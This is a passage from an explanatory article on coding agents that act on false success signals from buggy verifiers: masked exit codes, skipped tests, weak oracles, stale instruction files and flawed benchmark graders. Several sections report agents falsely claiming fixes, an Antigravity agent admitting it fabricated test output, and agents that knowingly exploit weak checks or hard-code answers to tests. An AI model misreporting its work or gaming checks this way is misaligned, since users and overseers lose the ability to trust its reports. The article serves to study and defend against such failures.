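# Coding agents acting on false success signals from buggy verifiers

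## What is a verifier, and how can it report success falsely?

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands, so it can carry out programming tasks with little human help. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Because usually no one confirms each step, the agent relies on verifiers, which are procedures whose output counts as evidence that a task was done correctly. Test suites, grading scripts and second models acting as judges are all verifiers. A success signal is any output, from a verifier or another command, that reads as "it worked", such as the line "12 passed" at the end of a test run.

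A verifier can report success falsely, for example when the tests never started or ran on an old copy of the code. Programmers have the same problem, but they may notice that a normally long test run finished suspiciously fast. An agent has little to go on except the text it gets back, and it often uses that text to decide whether to keep working or stop.

### One turn of the loop

The program around the model, called the agent harness, sends the model a prompt containing the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a shell command. If the model requests a tool, the harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). This repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

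Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a short session in which a user asks the model to fix the failing tests in `auth.ts`. The model runs `npm test`, the usual command for running a JavaScript project's tests, and three tests fail. It reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, and runs `npm test` again. All three tests pass. The model then writes "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now" and calls no more tools, and the loop ends.

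That closing message is a completion claim, and nothing in the basic loop checks it against the code. GitHub's *The agent loop* calls its harness "purely mechanical". The harness runs the model's tool calls and calls the model again until the model stops, with no hidden calls to evaluate the work or check that it is complete. It always emits an event when the loop ends, but it emits a separate event for task completion only if the model declares the task fulfilled. When Copilot works unattended and stops without declaring this, the harness sends it a message urging it to continue. The model still makes that declaration based on whatever signals it has read so far.

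When a command finishes, the agent usually gets the text it printed and an exit code, which is the number a program returns when it ends. By convention, zero means success and any other number means failure. GNU's *3.7.5 Exit Status*, a page of the manual for the Bash shell, explains that this convention exists because it leaves one well-defined way to indicate success and many numbers for different kinds of failure. For example, Bash returns 127 when it cannot find a command and 126 when it finds the file but cannot execute it. Whoever wrote the program chose when it returns zero, and a zero from a test runner generally means only that none of the tests it ran failed.

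### The check during the work and the grader afterwards

In the `auth.ts` session, the model ran the tests itself and used the result to choose its next step. A check that the agent can run or read while it works is a visible check. Benchmarks add a grader, a verifier that scores the attempt after the agent has stopped, often with tests hidden from the agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from GitHub issues in popular Python projects, a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the ones that already passed.

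The grader exists because an agent's claim that it finished a task is weak evidence that it did. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end by writing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome that matters is whether a reservation exists in the database. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites a set of 1,750 runs covering 50 tasks and four models, in which one model submitted work in every one of its trials but resolved only 44% of them according to an external check.

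The same defect has different effects depending on whether the agent runs the verifier while working or a benchmark runs it afterwards. Suppose a test always passes because its writer mistakenly made it compare the program's output with itself. If the agent runs this test while it works, it stops early and hands over unfinished code. If a benchmark runs the test after the attempt, the defect doesn't affect the agent's behavior, but it misleads whoever reads the score.

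### False passes and false fails

A verifier can err in two ways. It gives a false pass when it accepts work that is wrong or that nobody did, and a false fail when it rejects correct work. Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls these misses and false alarms, respectively, which are older terms from decision theory.

The table below sorts 100 hypothetical attempts at a set of tasks, 60 of them correct. The verifier wrongly rejects one in ten of the correct attempts and wrongly accepts one in four of the 40 incorrect ones.

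| | Work is correct (60) | Work is wrong or undone (40) |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier accepts (64)** | 54 true passes | 10 false passes |
| **Verifier rejects (36)** | 6 false fails | 30 true fails |

The reported score of 64% is close to the true 60% because the two kinds of error partly cancel. However, 10 of the 64 accepted programs, or about one in six, are wrong. This may not matter to a reader who only wants the score, but it should concern anyone about to use one of those programs.

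That share depends on the difficulty of the work as well as on the verifier. Keep the same verifier and give the agent harder tasks, so that only 20 attempts in 100 are correct. The verifier now accepts 18 correct attempts and 20 wrong ones. The score is 38% when the true figure is 20%, and more than half of the passes are false. In general, if *p* is the share of attempts that are correct, *f* the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong attempt and *r* the chance that it rejects a correct one, then

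share of passes that are false = (1 − *p*)*f* / [(1 − *p*)*f* + *p*(1 − *r*)].

So a verifier that served well on easy tasks can become a poor one on hard tasks without any change to its code.

The two errors also have different consequences inside the loop. After a false fail, the agent keeps working. It may waste effort or damage correct code, but it looks at the problem again, and it or its user may find the faulty check. After a false pass, the agent tends to stop working, which leaves no one with a reason to look again.

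False fails still harm benchmarks. Anthropic mentions tasks that ask for a script without naming a file path, while the tests assume a particular one, so an agent can fail even if it follows the instructions.

### Test oracles

Verifiers make these errors because someone has to supply the right answer, which is often hard to get. Software testers call the part of a test that decides whether an output is correct the test oracle. The other parts (an input, a program and the output it produces) are usually easy to set up. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines the oracle problem as the challenge of distinguishing the desired behaviour for a given input from behaviour that may be incorrect. Without an automated oracle, a human has to make that judgement.

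*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates the idea with a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. A leap year is a multiple of 4, except that century years must also be multiples of 400. For the input 1900, the function returns "false". To judge that answer, the oracle needs a source for the fact that 1900 was not a leap year. Here the rule is short and public, but for most real programs nobody knows the right outputs in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort.

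Testers therefore make do with partial oracles, which check some property of the output without needing the exact answer. An assertion states a condition that must hold, for example that any year reported as a leap year divides by 4. A metamorphic relation compares two related runs, for example by checking that the same year entered twice gives the same result. Differential testing runs two programs that should give the same output and treats any difference as a possible bug. These checks catch some bugs but miss others. Suppose a function omits the rule about centuries and reports 1900 as a leap year. The assertion holds because 1900 divides by 4, the metamorphic relation holds because the function returns the same wrong answer twice, and differential testing finds no difference if the second program contains the same mistake.

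The source of the expected answer also matters. An oracle derived from the existing code accepts whatever that code currently does, so, as Mughal and Bilal note, it catches later changes but not a bug that is already present. This limits its usefulness to an agent whose task is to fix an existing bug.

### Four places where a signal breaks

An incomplete oracle is one source of false passes, but there are also more mundane ones. The signal can become wrong at four points between the agent's decision to run a check and its reading of "success". The lines of code below are invented examples.

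**The check never ran.** A build script contains this line, in a project whose tests are in a folder called `tests`:

```
if [ -d test ]; then npm test; fi
```

The condition is false because no folder is named `test`, so Bash skips the command and returns exit code 0. If the author had mistyped the command itself, Bash would have returned 127 and the agent would have seen a clear error.

A test process can start without ever reaching the requested tests. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, describes attempts to repair Django, a Python web framework, in which an agent's edit put an undefined name into a function that the test runner calls while starting up. The runner crashed before it reached either of the two requested tests. Gao records this result as "unknown" because the tests neither passed nor failed. Four attempts broke the runner this way, and one of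 them still ended with the agent claiming that the bug was fixed. When Gao restored the original function only during startup, the requested tests ran and failed for all four attempts.

**The check ran, but its result was lost on the way back.** Here the agent runs the tests and saves their output to a file:

```
npm test &> results.log; echo "finished"
```

A script might run the tests, save their output to `results.log`, and end with `echo finished`. Bash returns the exit status of the last command executed, and `echo` succeeds whether or not the tests pass. If ten tests fail, the agent still receives the text "finished" and exit code 0, and it sees the failures only if it opens `results.log`. Pipelines, which feed one command's output into another, can lose an earlier command's exit code in much the same way.

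**The check ran and reported, but examined too little.** A test of the leap-year function might consist of this line:

```
assert is_leap_year(2024) and not is_leap_year(2023)
```

Both expectations are right, the test runs, and its result comes back intact. A function that checks only for divisibility by 4 passes it.

**The check examined the wrong thing.** This line has the right year and the right answer:

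```
assert not calendar.isleap(1900)
```

The test calls `calendar.isleap`, a function from Python's standard library. It never calls the project's own `is_leap_year`, which the agent was editing, so it passes no matter what the agent writes.

Gao found a subtler case, again in Django. The task was to make an output wrapper's "flush" command push waiting text through to the underlying stream. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open-weight model, instead added a flush to the wrapper's "write" function and left the "flush" command ineffective. The official test writes text, flushes, writes again and then asserts that a flush reached the stream at some point. The writes had triggered one, so the test passed and the agent reported a fix. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes and called the "flush" command alone, the patch failed. The patch also introduced a new error for output objects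 that can write but have no flush function.

That case could also count as "examined too little", since one extra line clearing the record would have caught the fault, so the boundary is not sharp. Jarmak makes a coarser distinction that is easier to apply, between whether the verifier ran reliably on the intended version of the code and whether its judgement can tell acceptable behaviour from unacceptable. A test run against a stale copy of the code does not meet the first condition, however good its tests are. Jarmak recommends recording such a run as "indeterminate" and repeating the check.

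Ordinary software development offers some evidence that a verdict can reflect the machine that ran the check more than the code under test. Ge and Zhang, whose work Jarmak cites, studied automated builds in 1,960 open-source Java projects. Developers reran only 3.2% of builds on unchanged code, but the outcome changed in about 68% of those reruns. Developers presumably chose builds that already looked suspicious, so the 68% figure does not estimate how often outcomes would change across all builds.

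### A broken check, an incomplete check and a knowing agent

A check is broken if it can signal success when what it is meant to establish is false. The skipped test command, the lost exit code and the test of the wrong function are all broken, and the flush test arguably is too. A check is sound but incomplete if everything it asserts is true of the code it accepts, but the task requires more. For example, passing the two-year leap-year test is real evidence that the code handles 2023 and 2024 correctly, but it would be a mistake to treat it as evidence about 1900. Nearly every test suite in use is sound but incomplete to some degree.

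In the remaining case, the check is just as broken, but the agent knows it. For example, the agent might see that the build script skipped the tests and write "all tests pass" anyway. Fixing the script removes this opportunity, but the agent might still exploit the next weak check. An agent can also knowingly exploit an incomplete check by writing code that returns the right answer only for the years in the test.

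The three cases can look identical from outside, since each can show the same command, success signal and claim of completion. Jarmak points out that a log of commands and edits may reveal an invalid action without showing whether the agent recognised and exploited a weakness in the evaluator. The model's written reasoning, where a developer can read it, sometimes includes a plan to exploit the weakness. The absence of a written plan is only weak evidence that the agent had none, because the visible reasoning may be incomplete or misleading.

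## Why does a command report success when it has not done its work?

A single shell command line can start several programs, but the shell returns only one exit code for the line. That code may come from a program unrelated to the tests. It may also come from the test program itself, which in some cases reports success even though it ran no tests.

### Pipelines

Agents often shorten a long test report by sending it through `tail`, which prints only the last few lines of whatever it receives. Suppose a project has 12 tests and 3 of them fail:

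```
pytest tests                 # exit code 1
pytest tests | tail -n 1     # exit code 0
set -o pipefail
pytest tests | tail -n 1     # exit code 1
```

The first line runs pytest, a common Python test runner, on its own. Three tests fail, pytest returns 1, and Bash passes that 1 to the agent.

The vertical bar in the second line pipes pytest's output to `tail`. Pytest still returns 1. `tail` prints the last line of the report, "3 failed, 9 passed", and returns 0 because it printed the line successfully. By default, Bash returns only the last program's exit code, so the agent gets 0. Atlassian's *Pipelines builds succeeds even on command failure* explains this behavior for users of its build service.

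The third line turns on an option called pipefail. Bash then returns the rightmost non-zero exit code in the pipeline, or 0 if every program returned 0, so the fourth line returns pytest's 1. The option lasts only as long as the shell session. If a harness starts a new shell for each command, the agent has to set it each time.

Pipefail can also cause false failures. In `yes | head -n 1`, `yes` prints "y" forever, and `head` takes the first line and exits. The operating system then stops `yes` because nothing is reading its output. With pipefail on, the pipeline returns 141, a failure status, even though it did what its author wanted.

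In the pytest example, the agent can still read "3 failed" in the text, so it has a chance to notice that the exit code is wrong. Sometimes the text disappears too. CLI Agent Spec's *Exit Code Masking in Shell Pipelines* describes an agent that requests a list of users from a service and pipes the reply into `jq`, a program that extracts fields from structured data. The service refuses because it has received too many requests, so the first program prints an error message and returns 1. `jq` finds no user records in the error message, prints nothing and returns 0. The agent concludes that there are no users. (The exact expression in that example would make `jq` stop with an error of its own, but the common variant `.data[]?.id`, which ignores missing fields, behaves as described.)

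Experienced programmers make this mistake as well. Bots test proposed changes to WebKit, the browser engine in Apple's Safari. Sneddon (2024), in *run-webkit-tests failing doesn't fail EWS*, reported that the bots showed a test run as passing even though a server the tests needed had crashed. The bot had piped the test script's output into a program that filters logs, and the run ended after 26 seconds with exit code 0. Sneddon suspected a recent change that uploaded the test logs to online storage.

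The project merged a fix in August 2024 but had reverted it by November. In April 2025 another developer wrote that the log filter had hidden an exception raised by a different test script. The problem was hard to fix partly because some shells lacked pipefail, which POSIX, the standard that Unix shells follow, added only in 2024. The developers discussed switching the bots to Bash, and the project merged a second fix in May 2025.

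A related WebKit bug appeared a few months later. Lopez Perez (2025), in *The return code from the command executed is not forwarded properly*, found that one group of tests always returned 0 on the bots. In one log, 1,886 of 1,926 tests had succeeded, so the exit code should have been 40, the number of failures. Using a count as an exit code is also risky because Unix systems keep only the lowest eight bits, so 256 failures would come back as 0 unless the program caps the count.

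### Errors hidden on purpose

Some shell code discards failures deliberately. Programmers often add `|| true` to clean-up steps, such as deleting a temporary file that may not exist. Bash runs the command after `||` only if the first one fails, and `true` does nothing and returns 0, so the whole line returns 0 either way. `pytest tests || true` therefore reports success even when tests fail.

The setting `set -e` makes a script stop at the first command that returns a non-zero code, and Atlassian turns it on at the start of every build. If a script contains `set +e`, which turns it off, the build continues past failing commands and can finish as a success. Even with `set -e` on, a build continues past the failing pytest pipeline above, because Bash returns 0 for the pipeline as a whole.

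Agents also often add `2>/dev/null` to a command. Programs send normal output and error messages through separate channels, and `2>/dev/null` discards the error messages without changing the exit code. If the agent also pipes the output through `tail`, it can lose both the error messages and the exit code.

### A test command that runs no tests

A test runner may start correctly and find no tests to run. In this case, Python's built-in runner, unittest, returned 0, the code for success, until Python 3.12 changed it to 5, while pytest exits with an error. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily an agent can lose pytest's error.

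Many code repositories contain a file named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` with commands and directions for coding agents, and the harness loads this file at the start of each session. In pyflow, a tool for analysing Python code, the file listed `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for one group of tests. The developers moved those tests to another folder on July 14, 2026, then edited the instruction file twice without correcting the command.

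The study used this outdated instruction and two others from active repositories. It gave agents 22 small bugs to fix, with the outdated line in the instruction file left in place, corrected or removed. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both running in Claude Code, attempted every task five to seven times with each version of the file, for 732 runs in total.

Agents given the outdated pyflow command used the old path in 78 of 80 runs. The folder no longer existed, so pytest ran no tests and exited with an error. But every agent that ran the command piped its output through `tail` or `head`, so the shell returned 0. In 64 of the 80 runs, at least one call on the old path ran no tests, and Claude Code marked none of these calls as errors. Sonnet's first check of the fix ran no tests in 19 of its 40 runs with the outdated command and in none of its 40 runs with the corrected one.

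The agents nearly always recovered. Sonnet's output still contained a message that the folder was missing and that no tests had run, and it went on to run real tests in all 40 runs. Haiku used the old path in 38 runs and discarded the error message with `2>/dev/null` in 16 of them, but it recovered in 36 of the 38. Agents fixed the bug in 79 of 80 runs, the same number as with the corrected command. The measurable difference was about two extra tool calls per run for Sonnet (7.8 instead of 5.8), though that comparison was exploratory.

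The remaining text probably explains much of the recovery, since it contradicted the exit code. The tasks were also easy for these models, so they made few wrong fixes that an empty check could miss.

None of the agents edited an instruction file, so the bad command stayed in place and the next agent to use it would hit the same problem. Sonnet told the user about the missing folder in 17 of the 20 runs where the bug report named the faulty function, but in none of the 20 runs with a vaguer report. In those runs, it had usually met the bad command earlier, while reproducing the bug. Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest that harnesses flag paths that don't exist, shells use pipefail, and agents treat "no tests ran" as a failure, but they did not test these measures.

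### Output that something else trims

An agent can lose the end of a test report without asking for a shorter one. RTK shortens command output before a model reads it to save tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. In RTK's *Output lost on composite commands (make ci-local / vitest)* (2026), a user who ran it with Claude Code describes a command that chained a style check, two test suites and a quality check. RTK cut the output 13% of the way through the first test suite and removed 1,379 lines, including the summaries of both suites. Saving the output to a file left the same gap.

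The exit code was 0, and the user described the missing summaries as listing only passed and skipped tests, so the success signal may well have been correct. But nothing left in the output confirmed it. The user asked for RTK to always keep the last 20 to 30 lines, since test runners usually print the overall result there.

### Commands that ask a question

In the pytest examples, the test program returned an error, but something else discarded it. A command can also skip its work and return 0 itself. Many commands prompt for input before they act. For example, `rm -i old.log` waits for the user to type "y" before it deletes the file. When an agent runs the command, the harness controls the program's input. If the harness has closed that input, `rm` reads an end-of-file marker instead of an answer, leaves the file in place, and returns 0.

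In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) say that agents rely on a "return assumption" that every tool call returns within a bounded time with its requested action finished. To test it, they collected 158 commands that prompt for input, taken from 77 programs. They ran each one with closed input, with an open pipe that nobody wrote to, and, where possible, with a terminal where nobody typed. They then checked separately whether the requested action had happened.

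| Outcome with nobody answering | Input closed (156 commands) | Open pipe (157) | Terminal (125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits until stopped | 14 | 101 | 123 |
| Fails with a non-zero code | 81 | 35 | 0 |
| Returns 0 without acting | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Acts without the usual confirmation | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Completes normally without a reply | 31 | 13 | 2 |

With closed input, about half of the 156 commands failed openly, which an agent can deal with. Eighteen, or 11.5%, returned 0 without doing what the agent asked. One of them was `docker system prune`, which should delete unused data but deleted nothing. Another 12 commands went ahead without the confirmation they normally require. One of these, `ssh-keygen`, created a security key with an empty passphrase. The study chose only commands that ask questions, so 11.5% is not a failure rate for shell commands in general.

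When an agent works unattended, the commands it runs usually have closed input. Seven of the eight harnesses tested, a group that included Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, closed the input of ordinary commands when no terminal was attached. The exception was Terminus 2, which types commands into its own terminal.

Yang and colleagues searched 89,047 public records of agent runs, containing more than two million shell calls, and found 1,345 calls in which a command waited for input. Such waits are therefore rare, but the count leaves out commands whose input was closed and that skipped their work immediately, because those never waited. The researchers replayed 123 distinct cases, and the command waited again in 70. When they closed the input, all 70 commands ended and 41 returned 0. Of those 41, 12 had not done their work, and another 6 had printed a failure that a pipeline then masked.

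### Telling the agent that a command is waiting

The repair, also called Receipt, keeps the command's input open and queries the operating system ten times a second to find out what each part of the running command is waiting for. This distinguishes a program that is silent because it is computing from one that is trying to read from the keyboard. If a program has been trying to read input that only the agent could supply, and for one second has printed nothing and done almost no computing, Receipt treats it as waiting for an answer.

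Receipt then stops the command and gives the agent a short report with the program's name, the last line it printed (usually the question), and a warning that nobody has verified any earlier effects of the command. The agent decides what to do next. For example, it might run the command again with an option that answers the question in advance.

In a test on 120 commands that wait at a terminal, Receipt reported 85% of the waits. It raised no false alarms on 119 other commands. A simpler method that stopped any command after one second of silence wrongly stopped 82 of those 119.

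The paper also measures the effect on agents, using pairs of tasks that differ only in whether a required program prompts for input. In one task, the agent has to add a column to a database while keeping the existing rows, and the script prompts the user to choose whether to rebuild the database. With its input closed, the script rebuilt the database without an answer and returned 0, and the agent reported that the rows "are still present". A hidden verifier checked the final state of each task, so a skipped or wrongly completed action counted as a failure.

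Five models each attempted 15 of the question versions three times, which gives 225 runs for each setup:

| Setup | Correct runs | False claims of success | Median time | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed input | 153 | 34 | 53 s | 4.4 million |
| Plain terminal | 158 | 28 | 105 s | 10.4 million |
| Receipt without its report | 162 | 20 | 66 s | 7.8 million |
| Receipt | 176 | 9 | 62 s | 7.9 million |

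Keeping the input open and interrupting the command, without the report, cut false claims of success from 34 to 20. Also telling the agent what the program had been waiting for cut them to 9. Receipt used 24.4% fewer tokens than a plain terminal but almost 80% more than closed input, where commands return quickly.

The direction of the effect is fairly certain, but its size is less so. The 95% interval for the reduction compared with closed input runs from 3.1 to 20.9 percentage points. All five models were open models from 2024, and stronger models may be better at spotting a skipped action. The report also didn't help every model. In a separate test, Llama-3.3-70B made 7 false claims with Receipt and 4 with a plain terminal.

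Keeping a terminal open causes a different error if the agent has already queued its next command. In the database task, Terminus 2 entered a queued `cd` command, meant to change folders, as the answer to the script's question, and the script rebuilt the database. With a version of Receipt that holds back typed input until the agent has seen the question, Terminus 2 completed all 25 question tasks, compared with 17 without it. The last 10 of these tasks were written after the detector was finished, so the detector is less likely to have been fitted to the benchmark.

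### Background jobs

An ampersand at the end of a line, as in `npm test &`, tells Bash to run the command in the background. Bash immediately returns 0, usually before any test has finished, so the code means only that Bash launched the job. An agent that needs the result has to check for it later.

The harness may kill a job before it finishes. Yang and colleagues ran a program that logged a heartbeat every two seconds, to see when it actually stopped. In Claude Code, a sub-agent (a second agent that the main one starts for part of the work) launched the program in the harness's own background mode. When the sub-agent returned, the harness killed the program without notice, 2 to 6 seconds into a planned 150-second run. In Codex CLI on Windows, the harness killed a foreground program 10 to 14 seconds into a planned 100-second run, but the agent reported that it was "still running".

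Agents already spend effort on this uncertainty. In logs from six developers at one company, agents issued 2,910 commands that only checked whether a process was still running.

### The Gemini CLI incident

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. Gupta asked it to rename its working folder and move the contents into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the incident to July 21.

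The agent could not rename the folder it was in, so it ran `mkdir` to create a new folder next to the current one, then `move *` to move the files there. It treated both commands as successful. When Gupta could not find the files, the agent searched and could not find them either. It then wrote that it had lost the data and that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently".

According to Gupta's fuller explanation, repeated in WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), `mkdir` had failed, so the destination did not exist. The Windows `move` command renames a file if its destination is missing, so each file took the name "anuraag_xyz project" and overwrote the one before, until only the last remained. If this is correct, one unchecked command led to the loss of the user's work.

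Gupta's analysis of what happened is probably wrong. Gupta wrote it with the help of AI and admitted to knowing almost nothing about the Windows commands involved. In a Hacker News discussion, copied on frontpage, one commenter said that `move` stops with an error when given several files and a destination that doesn't exist. Another said that `mkdir` does not normally fail silently, and that the last surviving file should still have been on the desktop.

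The final comment in the discussion quotes a message Gupta later posted under GitHub issue 4586. Gupta had found the files in the root folder of the C: drive after "a deeper search" and apologised for raising the alarm. Gupta blamed the confusion on the agent's replies and the later AI-written analysis. The AI Incident Database entry still describes the files as permanently deleted.

The agent guessed that `mkdir` had failed silently after it could not find the files. According to commenters who had read the exchange, `mkdir` printed no error, and only subfolders remained in the original folder after the first move, so the files had gone somewhere. One commenter guessed that the new folder did exist, but that the agent's shell had interpreted the path `..` ("one folder up") from a different starting point. Nobody seems to have confirmed this.

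The agent still made a mistake. It had no evidence that the new folder was where it expected, and listing the folder's contents before moving anything would have provided some. But it also wrongly reported that data had been permanently lost. An agent's reports of its own failures need checking as much as its reports of success.

### The Antigravity report

A user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool with a built-in agent, described a more extreme case in *Antigravity bug* (2026). The agent, running on Gemini 3 Flash, displayed changes to seven files, two of them new test files. The user clicked "Accept all". The agent then said it had implemented and verified the feature, and showed output from a passing test run. The user searched the whole machine and the project's Git history but found neither of the new test files.

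When the user asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that its file-writing tool had returned "Created file" when the tool had only proposed the change. If so, this was a false success signal much like those from the skipped commands in the RECEIPT study. The agent also wrote that it had made up the test output.

This is one user's account, and the proposed mechanism comes from the agent itself. The agent said that it had invented the test results, but also that it had run the tests and did not know why they appeared to succeed. Although the user states that none of the changes reached the disk, the agent's reply mentions one partial edit that the user had confirmed.

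The user's evidence consists mainly of file searches, Git records and the agent's answers. It does not include a log of the commands the agent ran, so it does not show whether the harness returned false output or the model wrote a test report without running any tests. In the second case, the model falsely claimed completion and no faulty verifier was involved.

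## How do test suites and text-matching graders pass wrong work?

A check can run to the end and return its result intact but still accept wrong work, because it tests only part of what the task requires or tests something else. Researchers saw this problem in automatic bug-repair systems years before coding agents existed.

### Automatic program repair

In the early 2010s, several research groups built systems that fix bugs without a programmer. These systems make small changes to a program, run the test suite after each one, and keep any change that passes every test. GenProg, the best known of them, reportedly fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs.

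In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar systems, RSRepair and AE. They call a patch plausible if the patched program gives the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it removes the bug. Every reported patch should have been plausible, because the systems were supposed to keep only patches that passed the test suite.

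| System | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Bugs reportedly fixed | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 55 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 24 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 54 | 3 |

Most of the patches gave wrong output on inputs that the systems had already tested. The patches passed because the test scripts checked a weaker condition than correct output. For libtiff, a library that handles image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program returned exit code 0, not that the image was correct. Of the 155 patches GenProg produced for libtiff, 137 gave wrong output for at least one test input.

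The plausible patches were mostly wrong too. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting a piece of the program or making it return early. Often the suite's only test of a feature was the one that exposed the bug, so removing the feature made the test pass. In one libtiff bug, a safety check against integer overflow sometimes triggered when it shouldn't. The suite tested that case but had no test in which the check was needed. The generated patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code on the machine.

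Judging whether a patch is correct is partly subjective, but Qi and colleagues backed each verdict of "incorrect" with a test case that the patch fails. They also built a system called Kali that can do little except delete code. Kali found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3, at least as many as any of the other systems.

When the researchers repaired the test scripts, added tests for the faults they had found and reran GenProg, it produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. GenProg probably could not generate a correct patch for most of these bugs, so nearly all of its apparent success came from weak tests.

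### Patched programs that run their own tests

GenProg's results for PHP, a programming language, had a different cause. PHP's test script is itself written in PHP, and GenProg's test harness ran the script with the patched version. A bad patch could therefore break the script that was checking it. The harness then read the result with these two lines of C:

```
int res = system(buffer) >> 8;
if (res == 0) { /* accept patch */
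```

The `system` call runs the test script and returns a number. Its upper bits hold the exit code, and its lower bits record whether a crash ended the process. The `>> 8` discards the lower bits, so if the patched PHP crashed, the remaining bits were zero and the harness accepted the patch. Only 29 of GenProg's 196 PHP patches were plausible. The other 167 and the 137 for libtiff make up all 304 of GenProg's implausible patches.

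Coding agents can also break the program that tests their work. Gao describes an attempt by Qwen3-Coder-30B to fix a bug in pytest itself, involving the mode of a file wrapper. The model also deleted the return value of a neighbouring function. Pytest calls that function at startup, so pytest crashed before running any of the four tests.

When Gao restored the missing return value, all four tests ran. The three control tests passed and the test for the requested bug failed, so the edit had not fixed the bug. The agent did not claim success, and Gao recorded the crash as "unknown". GenProg's harness would count some such crashes as a pass.

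### Tests with too few inputs

A test that compares real outputs still covers only the inputs its writer chose. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from SWE-bench, in which the task was to make a curve-fitting function in seaborn, a Python plotting library, handle missing values. One agent's patch removes the missing values from each column separately, then raises an error if the two columns have different lengths.

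The test blanks out five whole rows, so x and y are always missing together, and the patch passes. With real data the gaps often fall in different rows:

| Row | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | missing | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | missing |

Here the patch keeps 1, 3 and 4 from the first column and 2, 4 and 6 from the second. The lengths match, so it raises no error and would fit a curve to the pairs (1, 2), (3, 4) and (4, 6). The last two pairs are not in the data. If one column had more gaps than the other, the function would stop with an error instead of ignoring the incomplete rows.

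A test can also use the right kind of input but miss a fault because correct and faulty code give the same result for the values chosen. Gao found a Django patch that fixed one kind of sorting and broke another. It passed both requested test suites and all six final checks. To expose the fault, Gao used two records, one with key 1 and rating 1, the other with key 2 and rating 9. Django should sort them by rating, highest first, and select key 2. The patched version sorted them by key, lowest first, and selected key 1.

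If the two ratings are swapped, both versions select key 1, so a test with that data passes for both. Django's existing tests for this kind of sorting caught the fault, but the checks used to accept the patch did not include them.

### Matching text

In many benchmark tasks, the grader compares the agent's final written answer with a stored one. Exact matching requires the two texts to be identical. Substring matching requires the stored answer to appear in the reply. Normalised matching first converts both texts to a common form, for example by ignoring capitalisation or treating numerals as numeric values.

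Each method makes its own mistakes. Suppose the stored answer is "12.5", and the normalising grader takes the first number in the reply and rounds it to one decimal place:

| Reply | Is it right? | Exact | Substring | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 12.50 ms | Yes | False fail | Pass | Pass |
| Over 3 runs, 12.5 | Yes | False fail | Pass | False fail |
| Twelve and a half | Yes | False fail | False fail | False fail |
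| 112.5 | No | Fail | False pass | Fail |
| Not 12.5 but 14 | No | Fail | False pass | False pass |

Exact matching gives no false passes here, but it rejects most of the correct replies. It also rejects correct rounding, so a reply of "12.5" would fail if the benchmark had stored the unrounded value 12.4961.

WebArena, a benchmark that tests agents on websites, grades some answers by exact matching and others by substring matching. Zhu and colleagues found that its exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently, while its substring matching ignores extra content, so an agent can pass by copying out everything on a page. For some tasks, WebArena uses a language model as the judge instead. One task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The judge accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a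 total of 53 minutes, although the stored answer is 63. Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena's defects inflate scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

Graders can compare results instead of wording, but a question may have more than one acceptable result. BIRD, a benchmark in which agents turn questions into database queries, runs the agent's query and compares its output with the output of a stored query. In one question, the agent must find details of the country with the smallest population. If several countries tie, one reasonable query returns all of them and another returns just one. A grader that stores only one of these outputs rejects the other.

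In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) describe similar faults in their own verifiers. They built a catalogue of 69 agent tasks, such as repairing a ledger or completing a contract, each with an automatic check. The check on data-processing terms searched for required wording and accepted it even in a sentence that denied the obligation. The check for passwords left in code passed a file after someone renamed `password` to `passwd`. The check on commit messages had the opposite fault and rejected an exclamation mark that the official convention allows.

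Four of the six defects that Bhardwaj and colleagues first found by hand were false passes, and two were false fails. The checks' documentation mentioned three of the false passes but neither of the false fails. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that people writing a check think about the bad inputs it will miss, but usually don't think of the valid inputs it will wrongly reject. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the explanation is plausible.

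### When the wrong event satisfies a test

Some tests check that an event happened, without checking what caused it. The Django "flush" repair described earlier is an example. The official test for the fix does the following, in simplified form:

```
stdout.write('Working...')
stdout.flush()
stdout.write('OK')
assert underlying_flush.called
```

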